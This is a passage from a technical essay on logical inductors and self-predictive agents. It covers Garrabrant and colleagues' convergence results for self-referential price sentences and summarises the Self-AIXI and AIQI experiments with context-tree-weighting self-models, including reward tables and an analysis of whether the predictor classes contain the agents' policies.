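For each day n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8". If the price is below 0.8, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 0.8, ending up so close that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on. The fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, and if it converges, it converges to 0.8.

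A reflective oracle gives a random answer to such a sentence. The market is deterministic, but tiny differences in its prices look random to the traders. If a contrarian agent plays left exactly when the market's price for left is below 0.5, the price converges to 0.5. The price never becomes an accurate forecast of the agent's action, but no efficient trader can exploit it.

The market learns to predict an agent that behaves regularly. If the program always plays left, for example, each sentence "the program plays left at step n" is provable, and its price on day n tends to 1 as n grows. This holds even if the program takes far longer than n computing steps to choose, and even if it uses the market's prices to make its choice.

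Garrabrant and colleagues also prove three results about the market's forecasts of its own prices:

- The market learns its current prices. If a sentence's price lies clearly inside a range, the market gives a probability near 1 to the statement that it does.
- Today's price for a sentence approaches today's expectation of its price on a later day, such as day 2n. If the later prices follow a pattern that is easy to compute, today's prices already come close to them.
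- Given that a sentence's later price will be above 0.95, today's estimate of its probability is at least about 0.95.

The last result needs a gradual threshold, as the weaker form of calibration does. A sharp threshold fails for a sentence which states that its own later price will be below 0.5. If the later price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the market's price for the sentence, conditional on that event, should be lower than its later price.

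### What replaces membership

A logical inductor does not need a true hypothesis among its traders, but its market must be harder to compute than they are. If the market's prices took only polynomial time to compute, an efficient trader could calculate in advance whether the self-referential sentence's price would be below 0.8, then place a fixed order to buy or sell and gain at least 0.2 each time. By waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next, the trader could keep its possible losses bounded and exploit the market. So the diagonal argument still applies, but it excludes the forecaster from the class of traders, and the guarantee does not require the forecaster to be in that class.

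The guarantee is weaker than the one membership gives. Membership bounds the total forecasting error over all time by the logarithm of a prior weight. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that errors vanish in the limit, with poor bounds on how quickly they do, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Even calibration can look bad for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a hard-to-compute digit of π decides whether a whole block is true. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but after a long block of true ones, the average price is far below the fraction that were true. The average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but it may keep fluctuating. It does converge if we count only steps far enough apart that an efficient program can work out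 each outcome before the next forecast is due. When an agent's actions depend on the market's prices, which are slow to compute, those steps have to be very far apart.

In one respect, however, a logical inductor can do better than a Bayesian self-model. In the repeated L/R choice, a Bayesian agent that always plays R may never learn that it would play g after L. A logical inductor can assign a probability to the sentence "given the history up to round n followed by L, the program outputs g", which is true or false even if the program never plays L. If the program would always choose g there, every such sentence is provable, so the probability tends to 1. An agent that used these probabilities would come to value L at nearly 1, more than the 0.6 it gets from R, and would play L. This application is derived from the theorem and is not a published result.

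How the designer words the question matters. Suppose the agent instead asked how likely g is *given that* the program plays L in round n. If the program always plays R, that condition is false, and the answer is a ratio of two probabilities that both go to zero. The theorems do not ensure that this ratio is sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues regard reasoning from false assumptions as a separate goal and do not claim to have achieved it.

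### Experiments with a tractable self-model

A logical inductor is far too slow to guide an agent in practice. The experiments with self-predictive agents used context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A context tree specifies which recent bits matter, up to some maximum depth. The method averages over all such trees, but each prediction takes time proportional only to the maximum depth.

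Catt and colleagues started from the agent in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which uses context tree weighting as its world-model. The agent estimates the value of each action by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and averages their rewards. When a simulation goes beyond the futures the search has already explored, the agent picks actions uniformly at random. The Self-AIXI version instead picks them with a second context-tree model, trained on the agent's own actions.

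Each agent ran once in each environment for 10,000 steps, using 500 simulations per decision. At step t, it took a random action with probability 0.2 × 0.999ᵗ, or about 200 random actions per run. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Environment | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
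| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues consider the differences in the last two games insignificant. With only one run per environment, chance could explain small differences, though probably not the large ones in the first three. Both agents still search, so the experiment shows that simulating likely actions works better than simulating random ones, not that self-prediction can replace search. Catt and colleagues say the original agent can also reach optimal performance with more computation and data.

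Kim and Lee tested AIQI, which forecasts its own future reward without simulating anything. They gave it one context-tree predictor for each position in its rotation and compared it with the same AIXI approximation in rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid, using eight random seeds. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation for 10,000, with 200 simulations per decision in the first two games and 40 in the grid. They had reduced the number of steps, and the simulations in the grid, to keep the running time manageable. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three environments. Kim and Lee note that the AIXI approximation can perform optimally with orders of magnitude more computation, so this result applies to performance for a given computing time, not the best performance achievable.

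### Did the predictors' classes contain the agents?

The class of context trees almost certainly does not contain either agent's policy. A context tree uses only a limited number of recent bits, while both agents base their decisions on statistics from their whole history. Their exploration rates also change with time. AIQI starts by acting almost entirely at random, and its exploration rate takes about 46,000 steps to fall to its minimum of 1 per cent. During that time, the same recent history leads to different distributions of future reward at different steps.

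Even a very simple policy can fall outside the class. In each context, the standard method forecasts left with probability (n + ½)/(n + m + 1) after n lefts and m rights. If an agent always plays left in some context, the forecast after 10,000 lefts is 0.99995, but the product of all the forecasts is about 0.0056 and falls towards zero as the run continues. The mixture therefore does not dominate "always left". The real policy is not even absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, which gives probability zero to an infinite run of lefts. Still, the total log loss after 10,000 steps is about 5.2 nats, and the forecasts of the next few actions are very accurate, which is enough for agents that plan only a few steps ahead.

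The environments also suit this kind of predictor. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper once. This earns 0.25 per round on average if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The policy depends only on the previous round, so a small context tree can almost perfectly predict an agent that has settled on it.

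Catt and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI will generally perform well if the class contains a policy close to the optimal one, and leave the analysis to future work. The experiments are consistent with this suggestion, but it is not true in general, because the class in the earlier counterexample with the policy D included an optimal policy.

The experiments also don't test the convergence theorems. Kim and Lee's theorem for AIQI requires the number of predictors N to exceed the horizon H by a margin, but in their runs the two are equal. The term γ^(N−H+1) in the error bound is then γ, which leaves almost no guarantee for a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1. Both papers report rewards but not how accurately the agents predicted themselves. One could test how much it matters that the class contains the agent's policy by reducing the depth of the trees until they can no longer represent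 the policy the agent settles on, and measuring the self-model's log loss at each depth.
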